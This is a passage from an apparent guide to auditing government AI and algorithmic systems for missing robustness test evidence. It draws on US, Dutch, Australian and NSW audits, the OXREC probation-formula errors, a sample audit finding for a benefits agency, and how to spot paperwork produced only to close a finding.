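| Some work remained open | NASA had not finished monitoring protocols or an independent review for its one high-impact system | Who allowed the system to continue, and on what ground? |
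| Nothing public changed | Justice and Homeland Security, with 169 of the 445 systems between them, had posted no update | Does the agency have internal records that it has not published? |

The completed fields at Veterans Affairs could mean several things. If the tests took place before launch, the earlier blanks were a paperwork failure. If staff ran them in March 2026, the department had been using untested systems, some of which help to review colonoscopies and breast exams. Someone may also have chosen an answer with little evidence for it. The testing field is multiple choice, so only the dated test reports can show which of these happened.

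Reclassification can be proper. The Energy Department's two systems were Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory, and a general office assistant is seldom the main basis for a decision about anyone. But reclassifying a system removes the duty to test it without adding any evidence that it works. Brookings matched entries in the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 systems that agencies had moved out of the higher-risk category, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement. In more than half of these cases, the stated reason was that the output was not "the principal basis" for a decision. The government had narrowed the category's definition in the meantime. Agencies also decided that another 110 systems in the 2025 inventory were not high-impact, although policy presumes that systems of their kind are.

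In *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), a review of 433 AI systems at 70 organisations, the Netherlands Court of Audit concluded that Dutch agencies also have an incentive to classify systems as low-risk. The review also suggests that a retired system did not necessarily perform badly. The organisations had stopped using 141 systems, and they said that 82 of these had performed as expected or better. They stopped using some for reasons such as a lack of staff to develop them further.

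### From "not tested" to "not robust"

A system may work well even if the auditor is sure that nobody tested it. To judge how likely that is, the auditor would want to know what people found when they examined other systems that had been tested little. There are few such cases, and they are easy to misread.

Only three of the nine algorithms examined in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) met the auditors' basic requirements. The same failure rate can't be assumed for other systems, because the auditors looked for algorithms with a large impact on citizens or businesses and a high risk of careless use. The Court of Audit rules out general conclusions from such a sample.

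Each of the six failed because a high risk remained on at least one important element of the framework, which also covers privacy and computer security, not because it gave wrong answers. The Court of Audit found that three fell short mainly because the organisations could not show who had access to the data or could change the algorithm. Access controls matter a good deal, but an algorithm with poor ones can still calculate every housing benefit correctly.

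The nine are better evidence about what agencies check. Many of the organisations had set a clear goal for the algorithm but paid less attention to regularly measuring whether it still met that goal, and the benefits agency's position is similar. Several had never compared the algorithm's predictions with known outcomes, although they could have.

A more recent Dutch case comes closer to measuring robustness, because the inspectors read the program code. The Dutch probation service used OXREC, a formula that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend from 13 facts about them. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), the service's software swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people who were not in prison. It also gave drug problems too little weight, using 0.512 where the published formula has 0.571. Both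 errors had been there since the service began using OXREC in 2018, and the service had too few software tests to catch them.

To measure the effect, the inspectors generated all of the roughly 2.9 million possible combinations of answers and scored each one both as the developers intended and as the service's software did. They included two factors that the service had left out, one of them serious mental illness. The software put 21% of the combinations in a different risk category for general reoffending, usually one that was too low, and about 6% in a different category for violent reoffending.

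DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) overstates the 21% figure by reporting that the system gets it wrong 20% of the time. The simulation counted each combination once, regardless of how many real people, if any, it describes. It also compared one calculation with another rather than with what people did after release.

The service had arranged to have the faulty tool validated, but it had never validated its three other risk tools, which it used for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The inspectors found no errors in how the software calculated these three tools' scores, although it lacked the combined score that the manuals require when staff use more than one tool. Nobody has established how well two of the three predict reoffending in the Netherlands. So in one organisation with the same weak testing, one tool had given wrong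 results for seven years while the other three calculated scores correctly.

Neither one in four nor six in nine is a general failure rate. But untested systems should in general contain more faults than tested ones, because testing finds faults that people can then fix. Suppose that 25% of systems have a serious fault when they are ready to launch, and that good testing leads to the repair of four fifths of those faults. Then 25% of untested systems go into service with a serious fault, compared with 5% of tested ones. Untested systems are five times as likely to have a serious fault, although three quarters of them have none.

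With these invented rates, if there is a 9% chance that the benefits agency tested after all, the chance of a serious fault is 0.91 × 25% + 0.09 × 5%, or about 23%. If there is a 37.5% chance that it tested, the chance of a serious fault is 17.5%. Better proof that nobody tested barely changes the answer, because the main uncertainty is how often untested systems are faulty, and nobody has good figures for that. To find out whether this model is faulty, the auditor or the agency has to test it.

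### The agency's usual replies

Agencies rarely accept an empty folder as a problem without an argument, and some of their arguments are partly right.

A common argument in place of test evidence is that the system has run for years without an incident. How much this shows depends on how likely it is that someone would have noticed a failure. If the nightly scoring run had stopped, officials would have known by nine in the morning, so a long record without stoppages is good evidence of reliability. A wrong score, however, produces no error message, and a claimant whom the model wrongly flags has no way of knowing why. The Dutch Court of Audit noticed that organisations often took the absence of error messages as a guarantee that an algorithm was working. The probation service used OXREC about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. If earlier years were similar, the system produced some 300,000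 results before anyone noticed the swapped formulas.

Agencies also point out that officials make the final decision. That doesn't address which claims the model flags, and where it does apply, the agency needs a test of how well staff review works. Probation officers, for example, could depart from OXREC if they gave reasons, and the inspectorate found that their final judgement agreed with it in 78% of cases. This doesn't prove they relied on it too much, since two competent assessments of the same person should agree fairly often. But the software showed officers the score just before asking for their own judgement, and a training podcast described their judgement without OXREC as no more reliable than tossing a coin. Either way, their review did not reveal that the software was faulty.

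Agencies will often reply that the supplier tested the system, because Brookings found that outside contractors helped to build 72% of the deployed American systems whose origin agencies reported. OXREC shows why even a published test may not be enough. Its developers validated the formula on Dutch data at the service's request. The formula distinguished people who reoffended from those who did not less well than in Sweden, where they had developed it (an AUC of 0.68 against 0.75), and they lowered all the scores to fit the Dutch figures. This validation did not cover the software that the service then used. Checking that software against a few cases worked out by hand from the published formula would probably have revealed the swap.

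Another reply is that the tool isn't really AI. The probation service argued this about OXREC because the formula doesn't keep learning, but the inspectorate disagreed. Whether a tool counts as AI affects which law applies and the deadline for complying, but not whether its formulas have been swapped.

An agency that says testing would take more effort than the risk justifies is sometimes right, but it should be able to show the calculation. In the payroll example, a week without data raised the number of flags from 40 to 90. If each of the 50 extra investigations takes six hours, that week adds 300 hours of work. A test that takes 60 hours and would catch the fault four times out of five saves an average of 240 hours whenever such a week would have occurred. The test therefore saves time overall if the chance of at least one such week over the model's life is above 25%, and the agency already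 knows that its feed sometimes stops. This calculation leaves out the harm to the 50 households whose payments are on hold. For a tool that suggests meeting rooms, the same calculation would show that testing isn't worth the time, and a short note saying so would be a good reason for having no test evidence.

Most tests can run on a copy of a system while the service carries on, so an agency has no reason to leave a system untested for fear of losing it. Agencies sometimes confuse the disruption caused by testing a system with that caused by losing it. Losing a system can create extra work, which is a good reason not to switch one off lightly. The Dutch benefits office stopped using a risk model in 2020 because it did not meet data-protection requirements, and it then needed more people to check applications.

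### Who has to prove what

One view is that whoever deploys a system bears the burden of proof. The agency chose to use the model, has the data and the contract, and can test far more cheaply than anyone else. A claimant whose rent money is on hold has neither the data nor the contract and can't test the model. American policy places the burden on agencies for high-impact systems, as the April 2026 deadline shows. An agency that hires a supplier still bears the burden because, as the Court of Audit stresses, ministers and agencies remain responsible for algorithms they outsource.

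The opposite view is that a blank answer proves nothing about whether tests were done. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* publishes every blank as "not stated", never as "no", because an agency that left an answer blank has not denied doing the work. This is the right policy for a public register. Its compilers can't interview anyone, many of the answers were not yet due, and calling every blank a failure would have been unfair to any agency that had test reports but hadn't disclosed them.

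Much of the disagreement disappears once the two questions are separated. The burden of proof determines who has to act, and who bears the consequences, while evidence is missing. It doesn't show that an unknown error rate is high. The auditor can hold the benefits agency responsible for having no evidence without knowing whether the model works well.

Silence is stronger evidence that an agency did not test when an auditor has sent it a list of the records wanted, allowed three weeks and followed up with a reminder than when the agency has only left a box empty on a form. If the agency keeps decent records, its silence after such a request cuts the chance that it tested from 50% to 9%. Silence should also count against an agency because, if it never did, an agency with embarrassing results would do best to say nothing, and so would one that preferred not to find out how its system performs.

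The burden of proof also needs a limit, because no agency can prove that a system will never fail. It would be unreasonable to mark the benefits agency down for every conceivable test it hasn't run. The agency would meet the burden by providing results for the five agreed robustness claims on the version now in service.

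## Writing the finding and deciding what should happen to the system

The auditor now has to report that the benefits agency has produced no results for any of its five robustness claims. An audit finding normally has five parts, and a finding about the US tax agency, the IRS, shows how they fit together. It comes from a September 2026 report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), described in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026).

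| Part | Question | The finding about the IRS |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | What should be happening? | Federal agencies must manage the risks of high-impact AI under OMB's rules |
| Condition | What did the auditor find? | Four of five AI uses had no testing documentation |
| Cause | Why is there a gap? | Officials had not made it a priority to document or standardise their data checks |
| Effect | What has the gap led to, or what could it lead to? | Outputs might be inaccurate, biased or unreliable |
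| Recommendation | What would close the gap? | Adopt standard checks of data quality and document the results |

("Condition" is the auditors' word for the state of affairs they found. It has nothing to do with the operating conditions in a robustness claim.)

Auditors are most likely to overreach when they describe the effect. Missing documents do not make a model's outputs wrong, and TIGTA wrote only that the outputs "may" be wrong. GAO kept closer to the facts in an earlier finding about the models the IRS uses to select tax audits, because it described problems that follow directly from missing documents. According to FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models*, GAO warned that incomplete documentation could make it hard for the IRS to retain knowledge and use the models consistently.

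The cause matters because the recommendation has to remove it. The US Department of Agriculture's inspector general concluded in 2026 that the department had put introducing AI ahead of cybersecurity and governance, MeriTalk reports. At Veterans Affairs, the inspector general found that leaders' emphasis on "reducing barriers to innovation" had influenced decisions about oversight, according to FedScoop. A new test template will not change much if senior managers decided to put speed first.

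### Three wordings and what each must prove

An auditor can word the condition in three ways that sound alike to most readers but need different proof.

| Wording | What it describes | What the auditor must prove | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The system is not robust" | The system's behaviour | The version in service went outside an agreed limit under realistic conditions, by more than chance would explain | A flaw in the test, or proof that it used another version |
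| "Robustness has not been demonstrated" | The existing evidence | Somebody should have demonstrated it, the auditor asked everyone likely to hold evidence, and what they produced does not support the robustness claim | A sound test report |
| "We could not obtain evidence" | The audit | What the auditor requested, from whom and when, and what prevented access | Proof that the auditor never asked, or that the agency did send the records |

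Suppose two officials check 200 summaries against the agency's 2% limit on omissions. The auditor can report that the tool met the limit if they find no omissions, and that it failed if they find eight or more, because a tool with a true omission rate of 2% would do that badly just under 5% of the time. A count from one to seven doesn't settle whether the tool meets the limit, so the accurate finding is that the agency has not demonstrated robustness. This is true even of five omissions, although that rate, 2.5%, is above the limit.

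The limit for missing payroll data is zero, so one well-documented case is enough to support a finding. If the log shows that version 3.2 scored a claim with a blank payroll field, the auditor can write that the model is not robust to missing payroll data. The auditor can't shorten this to "the model is not robust", because the model may be robust in other respects.

One report can use all three wordings for different robustness claims. Many readers will take "has not been demonstrated" as a polite way of calling the system bad, so the auditor should add a plain sentence stating that the audit did not establish whether the system works.

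### How audit offices have worded the gap

In its February 2025 audit of the Australian Taxation Office, ANAO wrote that the office "did not provide evidence" of user acceptance testing, a trial by the staff who will use a system, for any of 14 models. It used the same words about performance benchmarks that a model should meet before launch. ANAO chose this wording carefully, because staff had signed test closure memos for 12 of the 14 models. Those memos recorded that a model had run successfully from start to finish, which it can do and still pick the wrong taxpayers. On monitoring, ANAO stated outright that the office did not monitor the 14 models' reliability on an ongoing basis.

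TIGTA limited its finding about the IRS to documentation. It reported that four of the five AI uses had no testing documentation, but accepted statements from managers and data scientists that they had checked the data for their AI systems. It also gave the result as 80%, which suggests a larger sample than five.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, relied on a questionnaire. GAO asked ten parts of the US Defense Department about one AI use each, including automatic target recognition. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports the answers. Three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after launch. Four said their offices had not identified operational risks, and four said that no requirements for their system matched the department's principles for responsible AI. To support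 these findings, GAO had to prove only that people gave these answers. Someone who hasn't heard of any monitoring may work in an office that wouldn't know about it. GAO cautioned that the ten cases can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026.

The Audit Office of New South Wales's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) calls assurance of AI "inconsistent". Of 15 projects reviewed, two had never gone through the state's AI assessment framework, which did not exist when they started, and four had no cyber risk assessment, according to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*. The auditors pointed out that current guidance covers a system's whole life, so the agencies need to assess the two older projects now, but they did not call those projects a breach. The auditor of the benefits agency could use the same reasoning if the model went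 into service before any testing rule applied to it.

### What they recommended and how the agencies answered

| Audit | Main recommendations on AI | Response or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Taxation Office | Policies and procedures for designing, developing, deploying and assuring models | Agreed to all seven recommendations, with performance monitoring of its models due by December 2026 |
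| US Defense Department | A charter for the council that coordinates responsible AI, and action on staffing | Agreed by email, with no completion date |
| IRS | Standard, documented data checks, and compliance with OMB's risk rules | Agreed, said the data checks were in place, and promised impact assessments by November 2026 |
| New South Wales agencies | Assess all required AI systems against the state framework | Deadline of 30 June 2027 |

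GAO's recommendations address likely causes. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and the division in charge of assessing, testing and monitoring AI had filled three of its ten posts. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation, so it is hard to know what the department's agreement to the recommendations will change.

Only the recommendation that the IRS follow OMB's rules leads fairly directly to testing. A department could carry out most of the others in full and still not know whether a particular model copes with missing data. That is understandable in an audit of a whole organisation, but an auditor who examines one system can ask for more. An earlier audit of Revenue NSW, the state's collector of fines and debts, came closer to requiring tests. According to iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk*, the auditors told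 the agency to keep a current risk assessment for every AI and automation tool and to document its "key expectations for accuracy and performance", which somebody could then test the tools against.

### Matching the response to the evidence

The auditor also has to recommend what happens to the system until there are test results. The auditor only recommends, and the agency's managers decide. They have four main options:

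- Continue with a dated test plan. Staff use the system as before while the agency carries out named tests by fixed dates.
- Restrict use. The agency stops using the system in the way most likely to hurt people.
- Run it alongside manual decisions, without effect. Staff decide without seeing the output, and the agency compares the two afterwards.
- Suspend it.

What should happen to the system depends on how good the evidence is, how much harm a mistake does, and whether the agency can undo that harm in time.

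| State of the evidence | Minor harm, easily undone (a letter in the wrong queue) | Serious harm that the agency can undo within days (a short payment delay) | Serious harm that is hard to undo (an eviction or an arrest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound tests with gaps, such as an older version | Continue with a dated test plan | Continue with a dated test plan | Restrict use to what the tests cover |
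| No tests and no known failure | Continue with a dated test plan | Restrict use | Run alongside manual decisions |
| No tests, and the supplier blocks access | Continue with a dated plan of tests that need no access | Run alongside manual decisions | Suspend |
| A test or incident shows a failure beyond the limit | Restrict use | Run alongside manual decisions until a retest passes | Suspend |

The third row is stricter than the second because an agency without access can't look for faults or confirm that the supplier has fixed them. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that an Air Force respondent to GAO's survey complained that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. An agency can still gather evidence without the supplier's help by running the system alongside manual decisions.

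The table is a starting point, and the law takes precedence over it. An American federal agency has to safely discontinue a high-impact system that does not comply with policy, whichever cell the system falls in.

The benefits agency has no tests and no known failure. Which column it falls in depends on how long it holds payments. After a two-day investigation, the agency can undo most of the harm by paying the claimant, but after eight weeks she may have lost her home. The most useful restriction is therefore to keep using the score to choose claims for investigation but stop using it to hold payments.

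That would lead the agency to overpay £192,000 a year, which it would later have to recover, if 600 of the 2,000 flagged claims contain an error, the average overpayment is £40 a week and an investigation takes eight weeks. But 1,400 households with correct claims would get their money on time. Some of the £192,000 would become debt for people who made an honest mistake, so the agency should at least warn claimants that it is checking their claims.

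A dated plan is the mildest option and the easiest to abuse. ANAO reports that the Australian Taxation Office approved its model-building platform on the understanding that staff would complete certain security checks. The platform has run in the cloud since December 2022, but by June 2024 the office had neither finished the checks nor planned them. A plan therefore needs to state what happens if the agency misses a deadline.

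### The case for and against suspension

One argument for suspension is that claimants bear the risk of an untested model while the agency gets the savings. Letting the agency keep using the model rewards it for not testing, and once the audit is over the agency is under little pressure to start.

Scale is another reason, because a mistake in a large system can reach many people before anyone reviews it. Revenue NSW can issue garnishee orders, which take unpaid debts straight from people's bank accounts. It issued 6,905 of them in 2010–11 and 1,517,748 in 2017–18, about 220 times as many, according to IDM's *NSW Automated Debt Recovery System Failed Legal Standards*. The state's Ombudsman later criticised the automated process, which Revenue NSW had used until 2022.

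The main argument against suspension is that something has to replace the system, and the replacement may be worse. Suppose the benefits agency went back to its old checklist. Staff used it to pick 2,000 claims a year, and 22% of those claims had an error.

| How the agency picks 2,000 claims | Errors found | Enquiries into correct claims |
|---|---|---|
| Old checklist, 22% right | 440 | 1,560 |
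| Model, if 30% of its flags are right | 600 | 1,400 |
| Model, if 15% of its flags are right | 300 | 1,700 |

Suspending the model would put another 160 people with correct claims through an investigation if it is as good as the agency hopes, and would spare 140 if it is as bad as in the last row. Nobody knows which is the case. The 22% also dates from when staff used the checklist every day, and may not hold for people who have never seen the checklist. Checking every claim by hand instead would take 20,000 hours a year, at half an hour each.

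The Australian tax office would have faced a similar problem. It reported that 97.86% and 99.60% of the closed cases selected by two of its models led to an adjustment to a taxpayer's claims. Switching those models off because monitoring records were missing would probably have sent auditors to more people whose claims were correct. But the two percentages don't show how many wrong claims the models missed, and the office reported the figures without its earlier baselines.

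Holding the manual process to the same standard as the model is fair, but agencies sometimes use this as an excuse to test neither. The model can also fail differently from officials, because it repeats a mistake on every similar claim until someone corrects it, which fixes it everywhere. Officials make different mistakes from one another, so a colleague may notice one.

The agency could compare the checklist and the model by having each pick half of the 40 claims that the agency investigates each week, without telling investigators which method picked a claim. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 22% and 30%, it would need about 470 claims from each method, which would take about 24 weeks. Suspending the model now would prevent this comparison.

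The evidence doesn't justify suspending this agency's system, because restricting its use would remove most of the immediate harm and keep whatever benefit the model has. Suspension would be justified if a test showed a serious failure that the agency couldn't quickly fix, or if the agency kept missing its test dates.

### The finding for the benefits agency

The complete finding might read as follows, with invented dates and details:

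> **The agency cannot show that its scoring model and summary tool are robust**
>
> Because the agency has stated clearly what the system is for, who decides each case and which harm to avoid, its managers and the auditors could agree on five robustness claims with limits.
>
> **Criterion.** Before management relies on a system that can delay people's payments, and after each significant change, it should have evidence that the system achieves its stated purpose under the conditions it is likely to meet. Management should judge that evidence against limits it set beforehand. The agency set the purpose itself. The other requirements are established practice in several governments, and the auditors told the agency at the start that they would use them.
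>
> **Condition.** On 2 November 2026, the auditors asked the agency and its supplier for test results for scoring model 3.2 and summary tool 1.4. By 23 November, the agency had produced none, and the supplier had replied in writing that it holds none. The project manager, the supplier's lead developer and the head of service could not name anyone who had run a test. The agency found nine of ten comparable records on request, so poor filing probably does not explain the gap. The auditors did not test the system and have not concluded that it works badly.
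>
> **Cause.** The contract does not require test results, and the project plan did not assign testing to anyone. The agency and the supplier each expected the other to test the system.
>
> **Effect.** Each year the agency holds payments on about 2,000 claims because of a score that it cannot show to be reliable. It does not know how many of those claims are correct, or what the model does when payroll data are missing. If the model handles missing data badly, more people with correct claims will wait for their money.
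>
> **Recommendation.** From 4 January 2027, the agency should hold a payment only when an investigator has recorded a specific reason other than the score. Investigators should read the documents that affect entitlement before they decide a case. The head of service should complete the scheduled tests on the versions then in service, and the agency should add testing and notice of model changes to the contract by 30 June 2027. If the agency misses a test date, or a test shows that a system exceeds its limit, staff should make decisions without that system's output until it passes a retest. If a result is inconclusive, the restrictions should stay until a larger test gives a conclusive result.

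The schedule would be part of the recommendation:

| Robustness claim | Test | Result that supports it | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful flags | Count the errors found in the past year's closed investigations | At least 25% of flagged claims, and at least 500 errors | 29 January 2027 |
| Missing payroll data | Feed blank, partial and out-of-date payroll files to a copy of the service, then run a one-day drill without scores | The model scores no affected claim, and officials check 95% of the claims within five working days | 26 February 2027 |
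| Small data differences | Change the income by up to 2% on 5,000 randomly chosen closed claims | At most six claims cross the cut-off | 26 February 2027 |
| Complete summaries | Two officials mark the summaries of 313 randomly chosen files | At most two omit an important fact, and at most two invent one | 30 April 2027 |
| Real decisions by investigators | Plant 61 errors in summaries, about three a week | Investigators miss at most two | 30 June 2027 |

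Some of these results look stricter than the limits the managers agreed because they allow for chance. For example, six claims in 5,000 is 0.12%, and the limit is 0.25%. The first test needs no new work on the model, because the agency has already investigated those claims and only has to count the results.

The auditor should send the agency a draft of this finding. If the agency then produces a test report, the auditor has to assess it and rewrite the condition. The published report should include the agency's response, as ANAO's audit does under each recommendation. A useful response names the person who will do the work and accepts or disputes each date. The agency may well object to releasing payments during investigations, in which case the auditor should print the objection with the agency's own estimate of the cost.

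### What the follow-up audit should check

An agency can agree to a recommendation and then do nothing. In its *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s...* (2025), the Defense Department's inspector general calls a recommendation "resolved" when management has agreed to it or proposed a suitable action, and "closed" only after the inspectors have verified the work.

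Agencies can take a long time to act on audit findings. GAO recommended that the Defense Department set a timeline for defining its AI workforce. The department partly agreed and sent a plan in August 2024, but had provided nothing further by September 2025. GAO has since suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to act on GAO's earlier AI recommendations. TIGTA lists both recommendations from its November 2024 report on AI governance at the IRS as open. In New South Wales, repeat findings rose from 33% to 42% of all findings on internal controls, most of which are unrelated to AI.

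The wording of a recommendation affects how easily an agency can close it. When the Defense Department issued guidance describing an annual review, GAO accepted that this met the intent of its recommendation about keeping the department's AI strategy current. That was reasonable because GAO had wanted a process. The benefits agency has to produce test results, so a document describing how it will test should not close the finding.

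A follow-up in September 2027 should start with the scoring log, to check that the version in service is the one the agency tested. The auditor can then pick ten cases from each set of results and watch staff rerun them. To test the restriction on payments, the auditor could take a random sample of 59 claims that the model has flagged since 4 January and check whether any payment stopped before an investigator had recorded a reason. If none did, the true share is probably below 5%. The auditor should also read the new contract clause and ask what happened the last time the supplier changed the language model. If nobody retested the summaries after that change, the original cause has not been fixed.

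### Signs of paperwork produced to close the finding

A language model can write a convincing test report in a minute, so a well-written report is not evidence that anyone ran a test. A real test leaves records outside the report. If two officials each marked 313 summaries at 45 minutes per summary, they spent about 470 hours in total, which should show up in timesheets. The marking records should also show some disagreements between them.

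Perfect results deserve a closer look. A tool that leaves something out of 1% of its summaries has only a 4% chance of summarizing 313 files without an omission. The auditor should also be suspicious if someone set a limit after the first run, if the same person made and approved a change (as ANAO found at the tax office), or if the record shows only that the program ran.

An agency's statement that it has finished is weak evidence. The Agriculture Department's inspector general warned that relying on self-reporting to track AI tools can create "a false sense of security", according to FEDmanager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*.

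Late documents are harder to judge. The Australian tax office put its first models for work-related expenses into service in 2021 but completed their data ethics assessment in December 2024, during ANAO's audit. A privacy screening, finished about 11 months after launch, concluded that no full privacy assessment was necessary because the project involved existing processes. Both documents still have some value, and an agency that has never tested its model can only produce late ones. An honest late document shows when it was written, and the auditor can ask what the agency changed as a result.
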